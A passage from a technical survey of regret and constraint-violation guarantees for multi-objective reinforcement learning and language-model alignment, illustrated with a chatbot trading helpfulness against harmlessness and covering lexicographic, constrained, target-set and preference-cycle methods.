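In the bounds, m is the number of Pareto-optimal arms and L measures how sharply the utility responds to changes in the rewards. Measuring four arms per round instead of one halves the first hypervolume term and the regret bound. The second hypervolume term stays the same because it comes from noise in the outcomes of the arms used. In simulations with 24 arms and four objectives, measuring more arms made the gap and the regret shrink faster.

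Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose each style always gets exactly its listed scores. A chatbot that sends one answer in style A, one in style C and 9,998 in style D has no hypervolume gap, because every past outcome still counts toward the hypervolume. A user who cares only about helpfulness still loses 0.5 on almost every answer. A chatbot that always uses A has no regret for this user, but its hypervolume is only 0.18 out of an available 0.565.

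Noise makes the hypervolume gap an even weaker measure, because Shi computes it from individual outcomes instead of averages. Suppose each answer scores either 0 or 1 on each objective, independently, with the listed scores as probabilities. An answer in style D then scores (1, 1) with probability 0.16. Once one answer scores (1, 1), the recorded outcomes cover the largest possible volume and the gap is zero, even if the chatbot has only used style D.

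## Ranked objectives and minimum thresholds

Many designers would describe their priorities as "safety first" rather than as a set of weights. This could mean a ranking, where the chatbot maximises harmlessness and uses helpfulness only to break ties. It could also mean a threshold, where the chatbot maximises helpfulness while keeping harmlessness at or above a set level, such as 0.5. The ranking selects C, while the 0.5 threshold selects B among the fixed styles, or a mixture of A and C if the chatbot may randomise.

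### Regret with ranked objectives

A ranking compares value vectors the way a dictionary orders words, so researchers call it lexicographic. The first objective on which two vectors differ decides between them. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) introduced lexicographic regret, which keeps a separate total for each objective. If π* is the lexicographically best policy, the regret on objective i after K episodes is

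Rᵢ(K) = Σₖ [Vᵢ(π*) − Vᵢ(πₖ)].

When harmlessness ranks first, the benchmark is C. Each answer in style B then adds 0.4 to the regret on harmlessness and −0.3 to the regret on helpfulness. None of the four styles has positive regret on helpfulness, because C is the least helpful of them. Regret on helpfulness matters only when options tie or nearly tie on harmlessness. For example, a style worth (0.1, 0.9) would add nothing to the regret on harmlessness and 0.1 to the regret on helpfulness.

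*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) bounds all of these regrets for sequential decisions. Xue, Bu and colleagues call this the first regret guarantee for multi-objective reinforcement learning, but Wu and colleagues proved one for announced weights in 2020.

Xue and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of p known features of each state and action. They also assume that, compared with the best action, no action gains more than ρ points on an objective for each point of its largest loss on a higher-ranked objective. In the chatbot example, A gains 0.7 of helpfulness over C and loses 0.7 of harmlessness, while B and D gain less per point lost, so ρ is 1. If the designers added a style worth (0.9, 0.89), ρ would rise to 70. The learner has to know ρ in advance, and Xue and colleagues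 leave open whether similar bounds are possible without this assumption.

The limit matters because near-ties can mislead a learner. In an example from the paper, three actions are worth (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1), with the most important objective first, so the first action is best. A learner that removes inferior actions one objective at a time would quickly remove the second action, but would keep the third until it could tell 4 from 5. If it compared the remaining actions on the second objective before then, it would remove the best action, because 10 clearly beats 5.

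The paper's algorithm, LLRL, prevents this by using wider margins for lower-ranked objectives. In each state, it works as follows.

1. If the estimates for some remaining action are still too uncertain, take that action to learn more.
2. Otherwise, go through the objectives in order of priority. On objective i, keep the actions whose estimates are within 2 + 4ρ + … + 4ρ^(i−1) units of the best remaining one, where a unit is the current limit on uncertainty.
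3. Halve the permitted uncertainty and return to step 1. Once the uncertainty is very small, pick one of the remaining actions at random.

In the example, ρ is 5, so the margin is 2 units on the first objective and 22 on the second. If the estimates are accurate, the third action passes the first comparison only if a unit is at least 0.5. The second margin is then at least 11, which is wide enough to keep the best action.

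With high probability, the regret on objective i is at most of order

(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(i−1))·p·H²·√K,

up to logarithmic factors. The first factor is 1 for the top objective. For the chatbot's second objective it is 2, or 71 with the added style. Xue et al. (2025), in *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits*, proved a matching lower bound for bandits in which similar arms have similar rewards, so there the dependence on ρ is unavoidable.

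The bound is most useful when a few features describe a large problem. With 20 states, 5 actions and one feature for each state-action pair, p is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the average loss on the top objective to 1 point out of 10 then takes about 100 million episodes, compared with 100,000 for the best single-reward algorithms. If the linear model is wrong by up to ε, the bound also gains a term of order ε·p·H² per episode that does not shrink with more training. With 100 features and 10 steps, an error of 0.0001 allows a loss of 1 point per episode.

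A strict ranking places C above the added style at (0.9, 0.89), giving up 0.7 of helpfulness for only 0.01 of harmlessness. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore allows some slack on each objective. Its method keeps every policy within that slack of the best value, then compares the remaining policies on the next objective. Among the original four styles, a slack of 0.4 on harmlessness keeps B and C, and B is chosen because it is more helpful. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same choice, because slack is a threshold measured down from the best available value.

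### Regret and violation

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one objective while keeping the others at or above fixed thresholds. If harmlessness must average at least 0.5 and the policy can randomise, the best policy uses A with probability 4/7 and C otherwise, which gives average scores of (0.6, 0.5). This meets the threshold on average, but four in seven answers score only 0.2 on harmlessness.

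Researchers report two numbers for a learner, its regret on the main objective and its total violation of the thresholds. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding them up. If b is the threshold and Vₖ the learner's expected harmlessness in episode k, then

- weak violation is Σₖ (b − Vₖ), so very safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, and
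- strong violation is Σₖ max(b − Vₖ, 0), so nothing cancels.

Weak and strong regret differ in the same way. The table compares five chatbots over 7,000 answers, with (0.6, 0.5) as the benchmark.

| Behaviour | Weak regret | Strong regret | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws A or C afresh for every answer (4/7 and 3/7) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A for 4,000 answers, then C for 3,000 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
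| Always B | 700 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | −2,100 | 0 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Always C | 2,800 | 2,800 | −2,800 | 0 |

The second chatbot has no weak regret or weak violation, although its first 4,000 users all get risky answers. Strong violation counts those answers. A bound on strong violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total is at most 100, no more than 1,000 episodes can fall short by 0.1 or more. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives automated anaesthesia as a case where later caution cannot undo an earlier breach.

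Strong violation still depends on each policy's average, not on individual answers. So the first chatbot has no strong violation, even though it gives about as many risky answers as the second.

### Average policies and the last policy

Most practical algorithms for these problems are primal-dual. They attach a price y to the threshold and maximise

helpfulness + y·(harmlessness − 0.5),

raising y when harmlessness is below 0.5 and lowering it when harmlessness is above. For the chatbot, A scores 0.9 − 0.3y and C scores 0.2 + 0.4y. A is best when y is below 1 and C when y is above 1. At exactly 1, the objectives have equal weight, so every mixture of A and C ties. The chatbot uses A until the price passes 1, then C until the price falls below 1, and so on. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, but they oscillate too.

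The average of the policies over training approaches the right mixture, but the last policy, or "last iterate", may be close to A or to C. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why a guarantee for the average has little practical use. To deploy the average, developers would have to store every past policy and draw one at random, and the policy they drew could violate the threshold badly. Nor can they average the parameters of a large model, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out.

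The usual remedy is to add a bonus for randomness in the policy and a penalty on large Lagrange multipliers, which gives the problem a single solution for the learner to converge to. Müller and colleagues used this approach to build the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear strong regret and violation. But both grow as T^0.93 over T episodes. Ignoring constants, each still averages 0.38 per episode after a million episodes.

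Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps strong violation nearly constant by starting with a stricter threshold and relaxing it as its estimates improve. If the chatbot had to reach 0.6 instead of 0.5 on harmlessness, its best mixture would score 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, so a margin of 0.1 lowers helpfulness by 0.1. FlexDOME's strong regret grows as T^(5/6), which is 0.1 per episode after a million episodes, ignoring constant factors. Methods with guarantees only for averaged policies achieve √T for both strong regret and strong violation.

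In October 2026, Lu and colleagues reduced the number of policy updates needed to find a good last policy when the environment is known. Their single-loop method needs about 1/ε^3.5 updates to come within ε of the best reward and of every threshold. For ε = 0.01, that is 10 million updates, compared with 10²⁰ under Müller and colleagues' bound, ignoring other factors. The method also does not require the common assumption that learning may start in any state, which for a chatbot would mean starting in the middle of any possible conversation.

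*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that a last-iterate guarantee covers the policy developers deploy, not what happens during training. Such a guarantee suits a language model that finishes training before release, but a chatbot that learns from live users also needs a bound on strong violation.

### Thresholds in language-model training

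Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards inferred from human comparisons. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, adds a limit on the expected harmfulness of the model's answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit.

A limit on the average also lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. In an experiment in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training with Safe RLHF. The paper's own method penalises every unsafe answer and gives no credit for extra safety in other answers. It left only a few unsafe answers per batch. If each chatbot style always gets its listed scores, such a rule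 allows only B and C, so B is the best choice even when the chatbot is allowed to randomise.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO; Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons directly, without training a reward model. For each objective, it estimates the probability that people prefer the model's answer to a baseline model's. It maximises this probability on a primary objective while keeping it above a threshold on the others.

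1. Estimate the secondary objectives pessimistically, because estimates from limited data may be too high.
2. Raise the price of any objective below its threshold.
3. Give each answer in the data a weight that grows exponentially with its priced total, and train the model to imitate the weighted answers.
4. At regular intervals, replace the reference model with a recent version of the trained one, and reset each threshold to a fixed fraction of what that version achieved.

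Step 4 avoids a search for good thresholds, but the minimum can fall with each reset. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model drops to its threshold after every reset, a level of 0.5 falls to 0.17 after ten resets. Designers who need a firm minimum should set the threshold themselves.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on five language models with up to about 8 billion parameters. It beat the other methods on both objectives in many tests, but not all. On Mistral-7B, for example, MOPO scored 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.47 for harmlessness, while PARM, which follows stated weights, scored 0.48 and 0.47. The table shows a test with three objectives on Zephyr-7B.

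| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| RLHF on harmlessness alone | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO's answers were more helpful and humorous than PARM's, but less harmless. In another test, which limited answer length, the average stayed within the limits, though individual answers may have exceeded them. Agnihotri and colleagues leave a rigorous theoretical analysis to future work, so MOPO has no proven bound on regret or constraint violation.

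*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) presents an algorithm that reduces this oscillation. In each round, the algorithm first predicts the next policy and Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint), then uses those predictions to update both. This reduces the oscillation because the multiplier responds to the predicted policy.

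If the algorithm can choose any distribution over answers, the distance from the last policy and price to the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The proof makes three assumptions:

- some policy exceeds every threshold by a positive margin,
- rewards are bounded, and
- the reference model gives every allowed answer a positive probability.

A real language model cannot represent every distribution, and its updates contain errors. Under further assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy then reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error per round and the speed of convergence. If the distance shrinks by 1% per round, the bound multiplies the error term by up to 200.

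The optimal policy can also give unsafe answers often. Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between a useful answer that violates the safety requirement and a useless one that meets it. The optimal policy in this example gives the violating answer 30% of the time. The optimistic method converged to this policy, while the standard one kept oscillating.

Another experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model with deliberately large step sizes, which made the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety threshold and scored higher than the standard method on both reward and safety. This shows that it tolerates poor tuning, but not that it would beat a well-tuned standard method. The theorem does not cover this experiment exactly, because the experiment applied the prediction only to the Lagrange multiplier for the safety constraint and used ordinary PPO updates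 for the model.

### Thresholds or weights

Thresholds are easier to state than weights. Agnihotri and colleagues question what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean, whereas a team can test whether harmlessness averages at least 0.5. Changing the units doesn't change the choice, as long as the threshold changes with them. If harmlessness runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the threshold becomes 1. A threshold can also select B among the fixed styles, which no weighted sum can do.

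The exchange rate still exists, but it becomes harder to see. Among the fixed styles, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 replaces B with C and lowers helpfulness by 0.3. Designers who had seen this loss might have kept the lower threshold.

Thresholds can also be impossible to meet. No style or mixture reaches 0.95 on harmlessness, so a primal-dual algorithm would keep increasing the weight on harmlessness, and the chatbot would end up using C. Only C meets a threshold of 0.9, and nothing exceeds it, so the guarantees of Müller, Zuo, Li and their colleagues do not apply. If the threshold is instead set with some slack below the best available value, at least one policy always qualifies, but it can be unsafe if that best value is low.

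Finally, a threshold rule ignores any harmlessness above the threshold. If the designers added a style worth (0.49, 0.9), the rule would still select B among the fixed styles, giving up 0.4 of harmlessness for 0.01 of helpfulness. Under a weighted sum, the new style would score higher than B unless helpfulness had more than about 98% of the weight. The designers could keep the threshold and also give harmlessness some weight in the main objective, but they would have to choose that weight.

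## Regret bounds when objectives are learned from human comparisons

Most of the bounds so far assume that the learner observes a numerical score for each objective. In RLHF, people only indicate which of two answers they prefer, and the learner has to infer the scores from their choices. Errors in the inferred scores add to its regret. Even unlimited comparisons would leave some facts about the objectives undetermined.

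### What comparisons reveal

With several objectives, annotators answer a separate question for each: which answer is more helpful, and which is more harmless? The standard assumption about their choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer y a hidden reward rᵢ(y) on objective i. The probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ on that objective is

σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

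If the chatbot's scores were these rewards, annotators would find A more helpful than C in 67% of comparisons, but B more helpful than D in only 52.5%. It would take about 1,500 comparisons of B and D to reduce the margin of error to 2.5 percentage points, the difference between 52.5% and an even split.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine a reward's absolute level. Adding 1 to every harmlessness reward changes none of the probabilities, but it can change which style has the highest Nash welfare or meets a threshold. To fix the level, Xiong and Singh (2025) assume in *Projection Optimization* that a known baseline policy earns a known average reward on every objective. The model also fixes the units, because a one-point lead always means that annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time. An objective on which annotators agree therefore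 gets a wider range of rewards than one on which they often disagree, and so counts for more in a weighted sum, even if people consider it less important.

The learner chooses a policy π to maximise the inferred reward minus a penalty, β·KL(π‖π_ref), for deviating from the reference model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π_ref's. Regret is how far the learner's policy falls short of the best policy when both are scored by the true hidden rewards minus the same penalty.

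For weighted sums, the penalty lets developers train one model per objective and then combine the models without further training. They raise each model's probability for an answer to the power of that objective's weight, multiply the results, and rescale them to sum to 1. This gives exactly the best policy for the weighted sum. In the earlier example (β = 0.1, with all four styles equally likely under the reference chatbot), the best chatbot for helpfulness alone uses A 97.5% of the time, and the best one for harmlessness alone uses C 97.5% of the time. Combining them with equal weights gives 35% each for A and C, 21% for B, and the same 8% for D as before.

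### Distance to a target set

The shortcut fails for nonlinear utilities, such as the p-means discussed earlier. Xiong and Singh therefore turn the utility into a target set,

W = {z : every zᵢ ≥ 0 and (Σᵢ αᵢ·zᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≥ c}.

Here α contains the weights, a lower p favours balance, and c is the level that people require. A policy's loss D(π) is the straight-line distance from its value vector to W, and its regret is D(π) − D(π*), where π* is the policy closest to W. The table uses p = −∞, so both scores must reach c, and omits the KL penalty.

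| Policy | Distance, c = 0.5 | Regret | Distance, c = 0.7 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Always D | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Fair coin between A and C | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

With c = 0.5, B and the coin both have no regret, although the coin scores higher on both objectives. If c is exactly the highest achievable level, the closest policy also maximises the p-mean. For p = −∞, Xiong and Singh show that if c is off by e, the closest policy's lowest score is at most (√m + 1)·e below the best possible lowest score, where m is the number of objectives. With two objectives and an error of 0.1, the gap is at most about 0.24.

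The KL penalty is subtracted from the value of every objective, which makes targets harder to reach. With β = 0.1 and the same reference chatbot, the coin's penalty is 0.07, which lowers its net values to 0.48, below a target of 0.5.

Xiong and Singh's algorithm reaches the target through a series of weighted sums. (Its abbreviation, MOPO, is also that of Agnihotri and colleagues' unrelated method.)

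1. Average the value vectors of all policies so far.
2. Find the point of the target set nearest to this average.
3. Use the direction from the average to that point as weights, rescaled to sum to one.
4. Find the best policy for the weighted sum, add its value vector to the average, and repeat.

The algorithm finally returns a mixture that picks one of the policies at random. The proof that this works uses a plane through the nearest point, at right angles to the chosen direction, with the whole target set on its far side. The best policy π* comes within D(π*) of the set and therefore of the plane. The new policy gets at least as far in the chosen direction because it maximises the weighted sum. With accurate rewards, the average's excess distance then shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds.

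Suppose the chatbot starts with A and needs 0.7 on both objectives. A exceeds 0.7 on helpfulness, so harmlessness gets all the weight and the next policy is C. The average is now (0.55, 0.55), the weights are equal, and A and C tie. From then on the policies alternate between A and C, as in TchRL, and the regret bound again covers only the mixture. The mixture is 0.21 from the target set, while each policy alone is 0.5 away.

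### Learned weights and several groups

In the online version, the algorithm also learns the weights α. Annotators report the objective on which the two answers differ most, and the model assumes they name objective i with probability proportional to exp(αᵢ·|rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′)|). A and C differ by 0.7 on both objectives, so people with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness would name helpfulness in 60% of comparisons, against 50% for people with equal weights. This 10-point difference is a weak signal, and it would mislead the learner if people named the most noticeable difference instead of the one they care about most.

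Groups of users may have different weights, levels and values of p, so each group gets its own target set. Xiong and Singh offer two goals. "Consensus" minimises the distance to the region where all the target sets overlap. "Malfare" takes each group's squared distance to its own set, raises it to a power q, averages the results using group weights, and takes the q-th root. A higher q increases the influence of the group furthest from its target.

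Suppose 90% of the chatbot's users require 0.7 on helpfulness and 10% require 0.7 on harmlessness. Consensus ignores group size and selects the even mixture of A and C, which leaves both groups 0.15 short. Malfare with q = 1 and weights equal to the groups' shares selects A for 67% of answers, which leaves the majority 0.03 short and the minority 0.27 short.

### The regret bound and its constants

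For consensus, the mixture's regret after T rounds of online comparisons is at most of order K/(γ·√T), up to logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that rewards are linear functions of known features, and that the best policy's answers differ from the reference model's by at least γ on average on every objective. Without such differences, comparisons would reveal little about an objective's weight.

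The constant K can be very large because it is polynomial in e^(1/β) and e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. With β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000. Even if K grew only linearly with this factor, offsetting it would take nearly 500 million times as many rounds. The factor e^B appears because annotators choose the better answer almost every time when rewards are far apart, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. K also grows without limit as any group's p approaches zero, the value that corresponds to Nash welfare.

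For malfare, the rate slows to T^(−1/(2q)). Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many rounds with q = 1, but 10,000 times as many with q = 2.

The offline version uses a fixed set of M comparisons per objective. One part of its error shrinks as 1/√M and another as 1/√T, where T now counts rounds of computation, so more computation cannot make up for missing comparisons. The first part also grows if few comparisons test some combination of features.

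Real annotators may not follow a single preference model exactly. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows several sources to depart from ideal labels within a total budget, and proves upper and lower bounds on regret that scale the same way with that budget.

### Experiments with the target-set method

Xiong and Singh tested the offline version on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. They trained one model per objective, using existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and ran seven rounds of the algorithm. The table shows distances to a target set with p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, so lower values are better. "Fixed weights" multiplies the models' probabilities as described above, and "averaged models" averages their parameters. "Direct training" uses the p-mean itself as the reward.

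| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Target-set method | Fixed weights | Averaged models | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

The target-set method came closest to the target set in every row, but fixed weights and averaged models do not aim at that set. Direct training does aim at it, but had to replace negative rewards with zero, so it probably had nothing to learn from when rewards were negative. For harmlessness and humour, the target-set method and fixed weights performed almost equally well in three of five settings.

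Other results were mixed. In a test where the goal was to maximize the lower of two scores, the target-set method reached 1.10 on harmlessness and 1.30 on humour. A rival method trained directly for that goal reached 1.53 and 1.15. The rival's lower score was therefore better (1.15 against 1.10), although the paper reports better performance for its own method. The target-set method won the same test when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness.

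In the two-group test on harmlessness and humour, a similar rival method came closer to the target in two of five settings. The two-group test on harmlessness and helpfulness was in effect a one-group test, because the second group required only non-negative scores, which were already required by the first group's target set.

Xiong and Singh fixed the weights in advance and used existing reward models, so their experiments test the optimisation but not the learning from human comparisons.

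### Pareto stationarity instead of regret

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, aim for Pareto stationarity, which requires no target set. A model is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero, so no small change to its parameters improves every objective at a noticeable rate. The paper's abstract describes such a point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse, but its definition treats stationarity as only a necessary condition for Pareto optimality. For example, a chatbot that almost always uses D can be nearly stationary even though B dominates D, because it so rarely tries other styles that its gradients on both objectives are close to zero.

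Earlier methods compute a full gradient for each objective and look for the weighted average closest to zero. With ten objectives and ten billion parameters, this takes about 10¹² operations. PAMA, an algorithm by He and Maghsudi, replaces the gradients with advantages, which measure how much better than expected an output is on each objective. Because PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero, the weighted average closest to zero is the smallest advantage, which takes about ten operations to find.

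This simplification can stop learning too early. A chatbot that picks among its four styles at random averages 0.5 on both objectives. A is better than average only on helpfulness, C only on harmlessness, and B and D on neither. If developers apply PAMA's rule to each answer separately, the smallest advantage is zero every time and the chatbot doesn't change, even though dropping D would improve both averages.

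He and Maghsudi prove that the gradient tends to zero as training continues if losses are smooth, rewards are bounded and steps are small. They give no rate, so the theorem does not bound the loss after any given number of steps, and they do not compare the result with a best policy. However, the theorem does not require rewards to be linear in known features.

In experiments on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, PAMA trained more stably than a fixed weighted sum and an earlier gradient method, and generally reached higher rewards. Every experiment paired longer output with a second objective, which was positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. A film review can easily be both long and positive, so these tests provide little evidence of how PAMA handles objectives that conflict.

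### When preferences form a cycle

The methods so far assign each answer a reward, which forces answers into a consistent order. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, pooled preferences may have no such order. Suppose the chatbot has three users:

- one cares only about helpfulness and ranks A above B above C,
- one judges by the lower score, breaks ties by harmlessness, and ranks B above C above A, and
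- one has weights of 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.55 on harmlessness, and ranks C above A above B.

Of three people comparing styles A, B and C, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No style beats both of the others, so regret needs a different benchmark.

One solution is to treat the choice as a game in which two policies each produce an answer and the preferred answer wins. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that this game always has a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures regret against this standard. A policy's gap is one half minus its win rate against its strongest opponent. The table gives the three users' gaps without a penalty.

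| Policy | Strongest opponent | Win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Always D | B | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fair coin between A and C | C | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| A, B and C equally often | A, B or C | 0.50 | 0 |

Regret is the sum of the gaps over all rounds. A chatbot that uses A, B and C in turn has a regret of 0.17 per round if the opponent can change each round, but it would have no regret against any one fixed opponent. Lee and colleagues use the stricter definition, which lets the opponent change. If the average regret under this definition is 0.01, no opponent beats a random mixture of the learner's past policies more than 51% of the time.

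To learn such a game, Lee and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring answer y to y′ is

μ(φ(y)ᵀ·Θ·φ(y′)),

where φ(y) lists known features of an answer, μ is an S-shaped function such as σ, and Θ is an unknown matrix. Swapping the answers flips the sign of the expression inside μ, so the two probabilities add up to one. Two features are enough for a cycle. If three answers sit at equal distances around a circle, each can beat the next one. The Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards is a special case once the features include a constant.

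In each round, the algorithm estimates Θ from past comparisons and computes the equilibrium of the estimated game. It draws one answer from this equilibrium and another from a fixed exploration policy, then receives a human judgment of which is better. Regret is calculated only for the equilibrium policy, even though users also see the exploratory answers.

A penalty for leaving a reference model speeds up learning. Errors in Θ cancel out when a policy plays against itself, so they matter only to the extent that the strongest opponent differs from the learner. The penalty keeps that difference at order √X, where X is the learner's gap. With an estimation error of e, this gives

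X ≤ a·√X·e + b·e²

for some constants a and b, so X is of order e². The squared error shrinks roughly as 1/t after t rounds, and adding up these terms gives logarithmic growth. Without the penalty, the gap shrinks only as 1/√t.

The resulting bound is the smaller of η·d⁴·(log(T/d))²/C and d²·√T·log(T/d)/√C. The number of features is d, η increases as the penalty weakens, and C, which is at most 1/d, measures how well the exploration policy covers all feature directions. An earlier bound for KL penalties did not need this coverage but grew exponentially with η. Lee and colleagues' result holds for any strongly convex penalty.

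The bounds have good rates but large constants. With ten features, η = 1, C = 0.1 and a million comparisons, the smaller bound is about 3.6 per comparison, ignoring constant factors, even though no policy can lose more than 0.5 before the penalty.

### Cycles on several objectives

Lee and colleagues' game has one overall preference. With a separate preference for each objective, a chatbot may be unable to guarantee even the benchmark win rate of one half. Suppose the chatbot has only styles A and C, and annotators always favour the style with the higher score. A chatbot that tosses a fair coin wins only 25% of comparisons on helpfulness against an opponent that always uses A, and only 25% on harmlessness against one that always uses C. No other mixture has a better worst case. If the chatbot could see the opponent's policy first, it could copy that policy and win 50% on both objectives.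 With one objective, the order of moves would make no difference.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the best policy as the one with the highest win rate on its worst objective against its strongest opponent, with a penalty that keeps the opponent close to the reference model. After T rounds, at least one policy found by the paper's algorithm, PROSPER, falls short of this optimum by at most order 1/√T, plus a term for errors in fitting the model.

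Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and gave it a checklist for each prompt. When the judge compared answers on each item separately, its preferences still formed cycles, but less often than when it gave one overall verdict. The judge preferred answers from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PROSPER over the original model's answers about three quarters of the time, and over answers from a model trained on weighted checklist scores about two thirds of the time.

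### When people answer "incomparable"

Separate questions about each objective take more effort than one overall comparison. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) uses only one question, with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. People would tend to prefer B to D, and to call A and C incomparable. Developers often discard such undecided answers, but here these answers show where objectives conflict.

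The fourth label, "incomparable", makes learning harder. Let δ be the list of differences between two options, one per objective. "Equivalent" should be the most likely label when δ is zero, and "incomparable" should be the most likely when δ is far from zero in either direction along a line such as (x, −x). The loss for an "incomparable" label should then be low at both ends of the line and higher in the middle, but a convex function cannot rise and then fall. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves this way makes the loss convex for all four labels, so training can get stuck in a local optimum.

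Their own model gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual exponential way:

- "first is better" scores half the sum of δ, and "second is better" scores minus that amount,
- "equivalent" scores a constant, and
- "incomparable" scores another constant plus γ·√d times the standard deviation of δ, where d is the number of objectives and γ measures sensitivity to conflict.

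With N comparisons, the error in the predicted label probabilities shrinks as 1/√N if training finds the global optimum. If training finds only a local optimum, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink with more data and is proportional to the share of pairs that people call incomparable. Both bounds apply to the predicted labels, not to regret. Drago and colleagues give an efficient way to find the global optimum for two objectives, but not for three or more.

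Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate rewards, because the model uses only the sum and the standard deviation of δ. Rewards that agree on both fit the data equally well.

With two objectives, the data do not show which is helpfulness and which is harmlessness. A learner could find the right trade-off between A and C but swap the two objectives, so a request for the safest style would return A. One question about a pair of answers, where the more harmless one is already known, would be enough to identify them correctly.

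The strength of the conflict is also unknown, because larger differences between objectives have the same effect as a larger γ. Drago and colleagues therefore fix γ at or above its true value. If they set it to twice the true value, the learned scores for A are (0.725, 0.375) instead of (0.9, 0.2). A designer who puts all the weight on helpfulness then gets the policy that is optimal for weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the true scores. Suppose the chatbot also had a style worth (0.95, 0), which is best only when helpfulness has more than 80% of the true weight. No weighting of the learned scores would select it. With two objectives, every policy that is optimal for some weighting of the learned scores is also optimal for some weighting of the true scores, but part of the front can be missing.

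With three objectives, the labels can leave even dominance uncertain. Suppose one answer ties with another on helpfulness and harmlessness and beats it by 0.3 on humour, so that δ is (0, 0, 0.3). A difference of (0.2, 0.2, −0.1) has the same sum and the same standard deviation. The first answer dominates in the first case but not in the second, yet people would give each label with the same probability in both. Infinitely many transformations of the objectives leave the label probabilities unchanged in this way. They are the rotations and reflections that preserve the direction in which all objectives rise equally.

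The policy that is best under equal weights remains Pareto optimal despite these rotations. With three objectives, policies for learned weights close enough to equal are also guaranteed to be Pareto optimal. A single favoured objective can have a weight of up to two thirds if the other two split the rest evenly. If one objective has all the weight, another policy might improve all three objectives at once by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. Drago and colleagues describe the guarantees for more than three objectives as vacuous. Asking annotators about each objective separately avoids the rotations, because each answer concerns a named objective, but the annotators must be able to judge harmlessness without letting helpfulness influence them.

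## From low measured regret to good results for people

All the bounds so far concern a utility that the learner can observe or infer. How good the results are for people depends on the true utility, which differs from the measured one if the scores or weights are wrong or the designers forgot to score something that matters.

### How measurement error adds to the loss

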